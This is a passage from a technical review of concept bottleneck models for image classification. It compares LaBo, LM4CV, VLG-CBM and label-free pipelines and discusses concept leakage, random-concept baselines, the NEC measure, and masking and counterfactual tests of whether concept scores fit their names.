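Across 11 datasets, LaBo's accuracy averaged 85.7% with all the training images, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%, partly because LaBo's phrases and starting weights already contain information about each class, whereas the linear classifier has only the one image. With all the training images, choosing the phrases at random (85.1%) was almost as good as using the submodular method.

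### Names that a picture can't confirm

Language models describe what people write about a class, and much of that isn't visible. These phrases were among the three with the largest weights for their class in LaBo:

| Problem | Phrase | Class |
|---|---|---|
| not visible | "generally not painful" | dermatofibroma, a skin growth |
| not visible | "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | arctic tern |
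| advice, not a description | "keep bow and arrows in safe and dry place when not in use" | archery |
| contradictory | "white horn on each side" and "black horn on each side" | horned lark |
| gives away the class | "member of the daisy family" | Barberton daisy |

Label-free bottlenecks have the same problem despite their filters. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives "loud music" and "location" as examples. In the scene classifier, "good acoustics" and "the word 'bakery' in the name" also had some of the largest weights for their classes. The filters probably miss such phrases because CLIP learned from captions, and people who post a photograph of a concert often mention the music. CLIP can therefore give "loud music" a high score on the right pictures, and a filter based on CLIP's scores will keep it, but a person can't confirm or correct that score by looking at the photograph.

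Yang and colleagues had online workers check the five most important phrases for 20 classes in each dataset. On average, the workers marked 4.8% of the phrases as non-visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they didn't know. But a phrase fitted only 24.0% of the pictures of its own class that the workers saw, and only 14.1% of the ten pictures that CLIP scored highest for it. Yang and colleagues note that the tiny CIFAR pictures lowered these figures, and that LaBo's phrases did better on ImageNet than phrases from WordNet or Wikipedia. Even so, their summary that the concepts are largely factual is hard to reconcile with the 24.0% result.

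LaBo's selection of phrases seems to contribute to the second result. Phrases chosen at random fitted 22.5% of CLIP's top ten pictures, compared with 14.1% for LaBo's phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selection favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to pictures.

Workers were more positive about the names of the 4,505 units in the label-free ImageNet model. They saw the ten pictures that activated each unit most, and agreed that the name fitted in 76.4% of their ratings. Those pictures are the ones most likely to fit the name, though, and a name can still be wrong for a single image. For example, the model mistook a strainer for a kind of bonnet because its score for "a hat" was too high, and setting that score to zero corrected the answer.

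### LM4CV: a list short enough to read

Nobody can read 10,000 phrases, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, report that random words work about as well as GPT-3's when the list is that long. Their method, which other researchers call LM4CV, looks for a short list that still separates the classes:

1. GPT-3 lists visual features for each class, and these form a pool of phrases.
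2. Training adjusts K nameless vectors in CLIP's space so that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart with them.
3. Each vector in turn takes the closest phrase in the pool that is still free.
4. CLIP scores the images against these K phrases, and a new linear classifier learns to predict the class from the scores.

In step 2, the vectors could drift to places where no phrase is close. The training loss therefore adds a penalty to the classification loss, which is the average over the K vectors of

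√((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here e is one of the vectors, μ is the average of the pool's text vectors, and S describes how those text vectors spread around μ. This formula, the Mahalanobis distance, measures distance relative to the spread in each direction. If the text vectors have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, a step of length 2 counts as 1 along the first and 2 along the second.

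On CUB, accuracy was 31.7% with 8 phrases, 48.6% with 16 and 60.3% with 32. LaBo needed 200 phrases to reach 60.9%. Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the workers' yes-or-no labels for all 312 CUB attributes, and it reached only 47.4%. They conclude that the human labels are noisier than CLIP's scores, but the result doesn't show this, because a CLIP score can take many values and can contain information about the species unrelated to the phrase.

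The phrases can also be ones written for other classes. Using 32 phrases from a pool that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet's classes gave 60.4% accuracy on CUB, as good as using the pool written for CUB's own species. Some of the ImageNet phrases describe birds, since ImageNet includes birds, but the result suggests that high accuracy doesn't require phrases that fit the particular species.

With only 32 phrases for 200 species, few of the phrases fit any one bird. CLIP's scores are positive even for phrases that don't fit, so "bright red head and breast" can contribute to the decision about a yellow bird. Srivastava and colleagues found that LM4CV's explanations often named features that didn't match the picture. There is also no score that means "absent", which makes corrections awkward. Yan and colleagues move a score up or down by 0.03, an amount they chose from experience.

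### VLG-CBM: a concept counts only if a detector finds it

Srivastava and colleagues wanted labels that depend on something at a particular place in the picture, which CLIP's scores don't require. So they used Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase. For each phrase, it draws boxes around the regions that seem to match and gives each box a confidence score.

The names come from a language model, as in the label-free pipeline. For each training image, the detector searches for the concepts on the list for that image's class. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes has a confidence above a threshold T, which is 0.15 in the experiments. For the cardinal on the snowy branch, the result might be (invented numbers):

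| Concept on the cardinal's list | Highest confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.62 | 1 |
| crest | 0.41 | 1 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.18 | 1 |
| red tail | 0.09 | 0 |

The hidden tail correctly gets a 0, which CUB's species-level labels can't provide. The pipeline then deletes every concept that has no box in any image. This should remove "loud music", but one doubtful box among a million images is enough to keep a concept.

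A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to predict these labels. If o is the label and p the predicted probability, the loss for one concept on one image is the binary cross-entropy,

−[o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p)]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the concept is present and 2.30 if it is absent. Most concepts are absent from most images, so Srivastava and colleagues adjust the loss to compensate. They also train on crops that show only one box, with only that box's concept labelled as present. These crops focus training on the right region, but they can also produce wrong labels. For example, a crop around the cardinal's crest may include its beak, which is then labelled as absent.

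The final layer is again an elastic net, but with an average of only five concepts per class. With this limit, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% and 60.3% for the label-free bottleneck. The vocabulary remains large. On Places365, about 0.2% of the final layer's weights are non-zero, which at five concepts per class would imply a vocabulary of roughly 2,500 concepts.

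Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's human labels. Precision is the share of the detector's "present" labels that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the detector finds:

| Threshold T | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 |
| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 |

If 200 of 1,000 photographs show a crest, a detector with the middle row's values marks about 271 photographs, 194 of them correctly and 77 wrongly. Some of the 77 may be mistakes in CUB's noisy labels. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 loses about a tenth of the correct labels and leaves precision almost unchanged, so the detector's confidence barely distinguishes its correct labels from its wrong ones.

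The pipeline also produces wrong labels because the detector searches only for concepts listed for the image's class. It marks every other concept absent without checking for it. If the language model lists "crest" for the cardinal but omits it for the cedar waxwing, which also has one, every waxwing is labelled "no crest", even when the crest is clearly visible. To learn these labels well, a layer has to recognise the species to some extent, a shortcut that CUB's species-level labels also encourage.

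The boxes also affect only the training labels and crops. In use, the concept layer receives the backbone's vector for the whole image, which can include information about the background. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with CUB's birds pasted onto other backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 69.8%, and the original network's from 76.7% to 69.8%, so the bottleneck was only slightly less sensitive to the change of background.

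### Five results on the same birds

All five pipelines have results on CUB, but their accuracies are hard to compare because the backbones differ. The loss relative to the same backbone without a bottleneck is more informative:

| Pipeline | Concepts | Accuracy | Without bottleneck | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 112 | 58.8% | 61.2% | 2.4 |
| Label-free | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% | 2.4 |
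| LaBo | 10,000 | 71.8% | 75.5% | 3.7 |
| LM4CV | 32 | 60.3% | 75.5% | 15.2 |
| VLG-CBM | about 5 per species | 75.8% | 76.7% | 0.9 |

For LM4CV, the comparison uses the 75.5% that Yang and colleagues report for the same version of CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues present their model as much more accurate than the post-hoc bottleneck, but both models score 2.4 points below their starting networks. The difference in accuracy comes from those networks. Both groups used a ResNet-18 from the same public collection, but Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7% for it, while the post-hoc bottleneck group reports 61.2%.

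### Multimodal language models as annotators

In several recent pipelines, a multimodal language model proposes the concept names and a CLIP-style model supplies the labels, even though the language model accepts images and could answer "Is a crest visible?" directly. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a pipeline of this type for chest x-rays, in which GPT-4o suggests the concepts and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, scores them. Filters remove phrases of more than 50 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts whose highest score on any training image is below 0.2.

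The pipeline turns the scores into yes-or-no labels by splitting them into a high and a low cluster. This always labels some patients "present", even if nobody in the data has the condition. For example, if six healthy patients score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25 for a concept, the concept passes the last filter, and the clustering labels three of the patients as having it.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) classifies news articles that come with a photograph. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposes the concepts. CLIP scores each concept on the photograph, a text model scores it on the article's abstract, and the concept's label is the sum of the two scores. A first version of the bottleneck was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for CLIP without a bottleneck. But an article about a stadium can get a high label for "stadium"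 when the photograph shows a politician, and the sum doesn't show whether the score came from the text or the photograph.

Moreau and colleagues also use these labels as the truth when they measure concept accuracy, so a model that copies CLIP's mistakes scores well. Their measure of leakage counts only the information about the class that the model's scores contain beyond the labels, so it misses any class information in CLIP's labels that goes beyond what the concept's name describes.

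*Concepts from Representations* (2026) gives multimodal models a larger role. The method extracts concepts from the backbone's activations, then uses multimodal models to summarise and score them.

When a language model directly labelled the robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues, its average accuracy was about 80%, but it did no better than guessing on one concept, knees. To find such cases, a developer would need human labels for a sample of images per concept. Labelling 100 images for each of 4,505 concepts would take 450,500 judgements, or about 626 hours at five seconds each. A random sample of 100 images would usually contain no examples of a rare concept.

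The number of questions needed also limits how a developer can use these models. Asking about every concept separately for every ImageNet picture would take the same 4.5 billion questions that rule out human labelling. Asking only about the concepts listed for the picture's own class would take far fewer, but all other concepts would be marked absent without being checked, as in VLG-CBM.

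## Why can a bottleneck of meaningless concepts still classify well?

A bottleneck's high class accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that its concepts fit the images. Yan, Wang and colleagues found that as the list of concepts grows, a random set comes close to a carefully chosen one in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence of leakage.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar effect with concepts that have no names. Each concept is a random hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space of inputs in two, and each input is labeled by which side it falls on. One model learns to predict these labels, and a second predicts the class from the first model's outputs. These outputs predicted the class better as the number of hyperplanes grew, even when the outputs were hard (yes or no), and soft outputs always did better than hard ones.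 With enough hyperplanes, most of the information in the inputs reached the second model.

Suppose each input is a point on a map and each concept is a straight line across it. Three lines can divide the map into 7 regions, ten lines into 56 and a hundred lines into 5,051, so a hundred yes-or-no answers about which side of each line a point is on can locate it quite precisely, even if the lines mean nothing. If each concept instead gives a soft score from which we can tell how far the point is from the line and on which side, two lines that cross are enough to determine its exact position.

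### With enough random directions, nothing is lost

In many recent pipelines, each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's d activations, so each concept is a direction in activation space. Srivastava and colleagues studied what happens if nobody trains these weights and a random number generator draws them from a bell curve. They proved how well a linear classifier that receives only the K random scores can imitate one that receives the activations themselves. If w is the imitated classifier's list of weights, the average squared difference between the two outputs is at most

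λ (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² if K < d, and 0 if K ≥ d

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The average is over images and random draws of the concepts.

The second case is easy to check with two activations, a and b. Suppose an ordinary classifier computes the cardinal logit as 2a + b, and a bottleneck has two random concepts called "gsankm" and "qkfns":

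gsankm = a + 2b
qkfns = 3a + b

These are two equations with two unknowns, so the scores determine the activations:

a = (2 × qkfns − gsankm) / 5
b = (3 × gsankm − qkfns) / 5

Substituting these into 2a + b gives 0.2 × gsankm + 0.6 × qkfns. The cardinal photograph has the activation (5, 3), so its scores are 11 and 18, and the bottleneck's logit is 2.2 + 10.8 = 13. The ordinary classifier's logit is also 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. The two logits are equal for every photograph, and the same substitution works for every other class. It fails only if the two directions lie on the same line, such as a + 2b and 2a + 4b, and random directions almost never do.

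A bottleneck with only one concept loses part of the classifier. If that concept is "gsankm", the bottleneck can reproduce only the part of w = (2, 1) that lies along (1, 2). This part accounts for 3.2 of w's squared length of 5, so 1.8 is missing. If the concept is "qkfns", whose direction (3, 1) is close to w, only 0.1 is missing. The average loss over all possible directions is half the squared length, or 2.5. If the activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this equals the bound, 1 × (1 − 1/2) × 5. In general, K random directions capture an average of K/d of w's squared length.

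The bound falls steadily as K grows, but the actual error can reach zero sooner. If a backbone's 512 activations vary along only 100 directions, 100 random concepts are enough to eliminate the error.

The second case applies to any K ≥ d linear concept scores whose directions are varied enough, even if the directions aren't random and the names are excellent. For example, the label-free bottleneck for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 activations. If its final layer could use all the concepts freely, we would need evidence other than its accuracy to tell whether their names fit.

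### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested this in practice on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One vocabulary consisted of 2,500 random strings of letters, and another of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". Linear bottlenecks with either vocabulary were more than 85% accurate. With relevant concepts, a linear bottleneck reached 88.0%, and a linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 without a bottleneck reached 91.3%.

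Tapli and colleagues call the cause the linearity problem. The concept layer multiplies the activation x by a matrix W_c, and the final layer multiplies the result by a matrix W_f. The output is W_f W_c x, and the product W_f W_c is itself a single matrix. They conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant and that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept set.

That is true only if K is large enough and the final layer is free to combine the scores. With "gsankm" as the only concept, the product can only be a multiple of (1, 2), so the bottleneck can't reproduce (2, 1) and the choice of concept matters a great deal. If each class may use only one of the two concepts, it is limited to a multiple of (1, 2) or of (3, 1).

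The random strings met the first condition, because there were 2,500 of them and ResNet-50 has only 2,048 activations. The final layer had an elastic-net penalty, but it was evidently too weak to make the vocabulary matter. Tapli and colleagues don't report how many weights per class remained nonzero.

Even when both conditions hold, "redundant" describes only which predictions the model can make. Correcting a concept score still changes the output, and a score can still detect the concept it is named after, such as a crest. So the linearity problem undermines accuracy as evidence that the names are correct, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

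To address this, Tapli and colleagues use a non-linear concept encoder. It has two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the model no longer reduces to a single matrix. The encoder learns to reproduce a vision-language model's score for each phrase. With this encoder, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, and the results varied more between runs.

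This is a clear improvement, but the model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate, so the model with random strings was still about 60% accurate on a task where guessing gives 1%. The theorem suggests why. Apart from rescaling, the scores the encoder learns to copy are also linear, since each is the dot product of a phrase's text vector and the vision-language model's image vector. A perfect copy of enough such scores would determine the whole image vector, whether or not the encoder has a ReLU. The 25-point drop must therefore come from imperfect copying. Perhaps the text encoder gives random strings similar vectors, so their scores differ only slightly and copying errors hide the differences.

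The non-linear encoder also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, in which the final layer also learns to imitate the logits of the linear classifier that has no bottleneck. That raised accuracy to about 85.5%. They say the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. Their caution is justified because distillation trains the final layer to agree with a classifier that doesn't use the concepts, and any leakage in the scores would help it do so.

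### Judging a vocabulary before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test of the vocabulary that doesn't require a trained bottleneck. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores from a vision-language model, convert the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

If all 100 probabilities are equal, the entropy is the natural log of 100, or 4.61. It is lower if a few concepts stand out, which the paper takes as a sign that the vocabulary suits the images. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to about 39 equally probable concepts, and 4.50 to about 90.

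Tapli and colleagues report that the measure separates relevant from irrelevant vocabularies consistently across models and datasets, but their own numbers contradict this. The relevant concepts for CUB in this table are the human-annotated attributes:

| Images | Vision-language model | Relevant | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
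| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |

With CLIP, Roman law concepts score as a better fit for photographs of birds than a list of bird attributes. Across three datasets and four vision-language models, Roman law concepts scored better than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations. The measure seems useful with SAIL but unreliable with CLIP, which many pipelines use. It also did little to clean up a mixed list. When a quarter of the vocabulary was random strings, removing concepts to lower the entropy caught the strings only slightly more often than removing concepts at random (17.9%, compared with 13.7%).

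### Counting the concepts behind each class

Srivastava and colleagues take a different approach. They leave the concept layer linear and restrict the final layer. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = (non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

If three classes have 3, 5 and 7 non-zero weights, the NEC is their average, 5. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing bottlenecks at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. They gradually relax the penalty on the weights until the NEC is close to 5, then delete the smallest weights to bring it down to 5.

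The table shows accuracy at this setting. "Random" is a concept layer with untrained random weights, and VLG-CBM is their own method.

| Dataset and backbone | Random | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 53.7% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 14.6% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 3.8% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
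| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 3.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | – | – | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | – | – | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, random concepts now do much worse than the best named ones. Although all of these models use linear layers, the choice of concepts can change accuracy by 40 points or more once each class has only five weights. A linear concept layer is therefore not always redundant.

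The comparison is unfair to LM4CV, which scores very poorly. Its final layer connects every class to every concept, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total. On CUB, those five have to separate 200 species. The random layer has 512 concepts and can use a different five for each species. NEC counts how many concepts a reader has to inspect for one class, but it doesn't account for how many the training procedure could choose from.

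The last row doesn't fit Srivastava and colleagues' argument that a small NEC controls leakage because random concepts do badly under it. Random concepts are 68.9% accurate there, 15 points better than the label-free bottleneck with its carefully filtered phrases and only seven points worse than VLG-CBM. Their average over six NEC levels from 5 to 30 is 73.4%, so limiting each species to five concepts lowers their accuracy only slightly.

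The likely reason is that the backbone, a ResNet-18, had already been trained on CUB's species. In such a network, photographs of the same species tend to have similar activations, so each species has a fairly stable score on any random direction. If the species' average scores on a direction follow a bell curve, a given species is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on about 1.2% of directions, or about six of the 512. The final layer can recognise the species from five of those. CLIP didn't learn to separate these 200 species in particular, so its activations probably vary more within a species, and random directions are less useful.

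The margin over random concepts is a better measure than accuracy alone. VLG-CBM's margin on the birds is 35 points with the CLIP backbone and 7 with the ResNet-18. Accuracy is much higher with the ResNet-18, mostly because of the backbone itself. But even a large margin doesn't show that the concept names fit, because VLG-CBM's training labels contain information about the species, and that information alone can raise accuracy.

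### Do the top five concepts explain a decision?

Many papers explain a prediction by listing the five concepts that contributed most, where a contribution is a score multiplied by its weight. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether five concepts are enough. They deleted all but the five largest weights for each CUB species and counted how many predictions changed:

| Method | Predictions that changed |
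|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained at an NEC of 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM's result is nearly guaranteed, because it had only five weights per species on average. The other results show how much a short list of concepts can leave out. In one example, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, while those of the remaining concepts added up to 41.25. That sum may exaggerate the problem, because a contribution that is equally large for every species doesn't affect the decision. The pruning test doesn't have this flaw.

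However, the test keeps the five largest weights for a species, which are the same for all its photographs, whereas the usual explanations list the five largest contributions to the prediction for one photograph. A concept with a large weight contributes nothing if its score is zero, so keeping the top five contributions might have changed fewer predictions.

Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) makes it possible to list every concept behind a decision, but those concepts can still be wrong or unhelpful. Srivastava and colleagues still found such explanations after retraining the older methods at an NEC of 5. One of the five concepts LaBo used to classify a yellow bird was "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom". The label-free bottleneck still relied on features it classified as absent, such as "NOT dark wingtips".

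### Measuring leakage in bits

All of these tests infer leakage from accuracy. Information theory allows a more direct measure, in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose a dataset has four equally common species, and a bottleneck always gives the same "red breast" score to birds of the same species:

| Species | Red breast | Crest | Score for "red breast" |
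|---|---|---|---|
| cardinal | yes | yes | 0.97 |
| scarlet tanager | yes | no | 0.93 |
| blue jay | no | yes | 0.05 |
| goldfinch | no | no | 0.02 |

Identifying one of four species takes two bits of information. The correct label for "red breast" provides one bit because it rules out two species. The model's score for "red breast" provides both because each species gets a different score. The extra bit about the class is called concepts–task leakage. The score also reveals whether the bird has a crest, which the label does not, and this extra bit about another concept is called interconcept leakage. Measures of these two kinds of leakage are good predictors of how a model responds to corrections. They also show substantial leakage in concept embedding models regardless of the training settings.

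Both measures take the concept labels as the standard, which limits what they can detect. If every species in CUB has a different row of species-level labels, those labels already identify the species, and no score can add information about it. A model that only looks up the row would then have no concepts–task leakage.

### Training each score to carry only its label

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way people train these models. The usual loss rewards a "crest" score for containing the information in the "crest" label but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so the score could in principle encode the entire image.

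Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds that penalty. Training minimises

(class loss) + β × (concept loss) + γ × (distance of each score from its target)

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the label says "present" and −3 if it says "absent". Suppose the model gives "red breast" a score of 4.6 for cardinals and 1.2 for scarlet tanagers. The final classifier could use this difference to tell the species apart. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3, removing the difference. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which makes it hard to encode extra information in tiny differences, such as that between 3.01 and 3.02. Because the targets are fixed, a person can correct a score by replacing it with 3 or −3.

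Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some known properties of the images out of the vocabulary. They trained one classifier to guess a left-out property from the concept labels alone and another to guess it from the labels and the model's scores. They then measured how much adding the scores reduced uncertainty about the property, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about it. MPI3D contains pictures of a robot arm with an object, Shapes3D computer-generated scenes, and AwA2 photographs of animals. The minimal model here has the strongest of three penalties.

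| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information: ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Hidden information: standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Hidden information: concept embedding model | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Hidden information: minimal bottleneck | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Class accuracy: standard bottleneck | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
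| Class accuracy: minimal bottleneck | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all measurable hidden information, and class accuracy collapsed. The class in these datasets is an object's shape, which the listed concepts don't reveal, so the standard bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy came from information outside the vocabulary. Almudévar and colleagues are right not to count the collapse as a failure. The standard model also kept information unrelated to the class, including enough to remove 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D. Leakage can therefore occur even when it doesn't help the model predict the class.

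The results on photographs are less encouraging, with hidden information on CIFAR-10 falling only from 18.5% to 17.6%. CIFAR-10 is the dataset most like the large automatic pipelines, because its concepts come from the list GPT-3 wrote for the label-free bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues say removing all hidden information is still difficult for highly varied images and suggest the result depends on the backbone. Imprecise concept scores may also contribute. The models got about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, and the pattern of their mistakes can reveal what else is in the picture.

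The low figures for CUB are harder to interpret because even the ordinary network reaches only 3.8%. If the labels are the usual species-level ones, the listed concepts already reveal most of the hidden concepts, so the scores can add little information about them.

Leakage that matters can also occur when measured hidden information is low. With the weakest penalty, the minimal model's hidden information on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, yet it identified every shape correctly, compared with 30.1% of shapes under the strongest penalty. Enough information about the class was still getting through, but the measure didn't count it because it covers only the properties that the researchers chose to hide.

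With the penalty, concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB and stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10. The penalty also made corrections more reliable. In some standard bottlenecks, correcting many concepts increased the error. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. On AwA2, where all the models had little leakage, corrections worked about equally well across models.

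A developer can't measure leakage of properties that nobody has labelled, so choosing γ requires a substitute measure. Almudévar and colleagues suggest comparing the overall structure of the scores with that of the labels. Across their models, the rank correlation between this similarity and hidden information ranged in strength from 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the dataset.

Even a perfect minimal bottleneck is only as meaningful as its labels. Suppose someone gives each CUB species a random row of 112 yes-or-no labels and names the columns after bird attributes. A model could learn to recognise the species and output its row, with every score exactly at 3 or −3. It would have high concept accuracy, high class accuracy and no measurable leakage, even though the "crest" column would have no connection to crests. Eight columns would be enough, because eight yes-or-no labels have 256 combinations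 and CUB has 200 species.

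## Do the named units respond to what their names say?

A "crest" score that responds to crests should fall when the crest is hidden and stay the same when the feet are hidden. High accuracy can't show that the score responds to crests, because a model that recognises a cardinal can predict the crest from the species. Several groups have therefore altered the pictures and checked how the scores changed.

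### Hiding the part in the name

The earliest test, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), looked only at which pixels matter. It drew saliency maps for individual concept scores in bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues' design. In the example photographs, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg for "leg color", although the models had scored the concepts correctly. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few example maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that current saliency methods may not suit bottlenecks.

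Their test on knee x-rays doesn't need such maps. For each of the ten x-ray concepts, they trained a joint bottleneck with only that concept and measured its error (RMSE) in predicting the arthritis grade. The errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a classifier given the radiologists' value for the same concept. A score that predicts the grade that much better than the concept it is named after must contain other information. A finer gradation of the same concept could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because sequential bottlenecks, whose scores can also take any value but are trained only on the concept labels, had errors between 0.56 and 0.76.

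Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of the image with black. For each concept, they measured how far the score moved when they hid the concept's own part and when they hid a part that belongs to another concept. CUB lists only the centre of each body part, so they blacked out a disc around it and spared any pixels closer to another part. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object, where the concepts are objects such as "bowl". The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 1:

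| Images | Model | Own part hidden | Another part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

The changes in the third column would be small even for a well-grounded model, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a score already near zero should barely change when the part is hidden. Comparing the two columns is more informative. On the birds, hiding the tail affects the tail scores hardly more than hiding some other part does. In one example, the predicted tail colour stays the same after the whole tail is hidden. CUB's species-level labels encourage this. The standard bottleneck does better on COCO, where a concept can't be inferred from the species.

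Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because these models did better in a different test, which used artificial pictures with a square or a triangle at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the data contained no shortcuts. A program then searched for changes outside a shape's own area that would move that shape's score the most. It could move the score by 1.00, the full range, in a standard seven-layer bottleneck and by 0.72 in a concept embedding model.

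The masking results for the same kind of pictures favor the standard model instead. Hiding the shape itself moved the standard model's score by 0.50 on average, and hiding a different shape moved it by 0.05. For the concept embedding model, the two figures were 0.38 and 0.36. The standard model's figures are close to the ideal of 0.50 and 0. A model that gives one fixed answer for a blank position will be wrong about half of the hidden shapes, so hiding the shape itself should move its score by 1 on half of the pictures and by 0 on the rest. The search finds changes that an attacker could make, and many neural networks are vulnerable to those. Masking is the more relevant test for someone who reads the scores on ordinary pictures, and it gives no reason to prefer concept embedding models.

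Why would a score depend on other parts of the bird at all? Raman and colleagues show that correlated concepts are enough. Suppose a model already detects some other concepts perfectly, and s of them can serve as clues to the tail colour. If each clue applies to at least a share β of the images and is wrong at most a share α of the time, some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

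α + (1 − β)^s

With five clues that each apply to half of the photographs and are right 95% of the time, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that no clue applies. It assumes that the clues are independent, which bird colours aren't. But the calculation shows how a model could be about 92% accurate on tails without using any information from the tail itself. This suggests training on data with more varied combinations of concepts. In the paper's experiments, scores for images that shared a concept but differed in other ways agreed better when the training set contained more combinations.

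### Giving a blue jay a yellow crown

Black patches are unusual in photographs, so a score may react to the patch itself. Replacing a feature with a different one avoids this and tests two scores, since the score for the old feature should fall and the score for the new one should rise. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 38,400 generated pictures of CUB species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown or a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak.

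Image generators have trouble with such requests. They start from random noise, and at each step they estimate the noise in the picture and remove a little of it, guided by a text prompt. When Bader and colleagues asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, they got an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two pictures at once from the same noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Wherever the two noise estimates were similar, they used the average for both pictures. They weakened this link as the pictures took shape, and at the end they kept only the blue jay picture.

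The researchers began with 33 species and 45 attributes, which make 1,485 combinations, and generated 500 pictures of each combination. A multimodal model checked whether the new attribute was visible, and they kept the 50 pictures of each combination in which it was most confident. People then removed unreliable attributes and combinations, leaving 768 combinations with 32 attributes. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts, human reviewers judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

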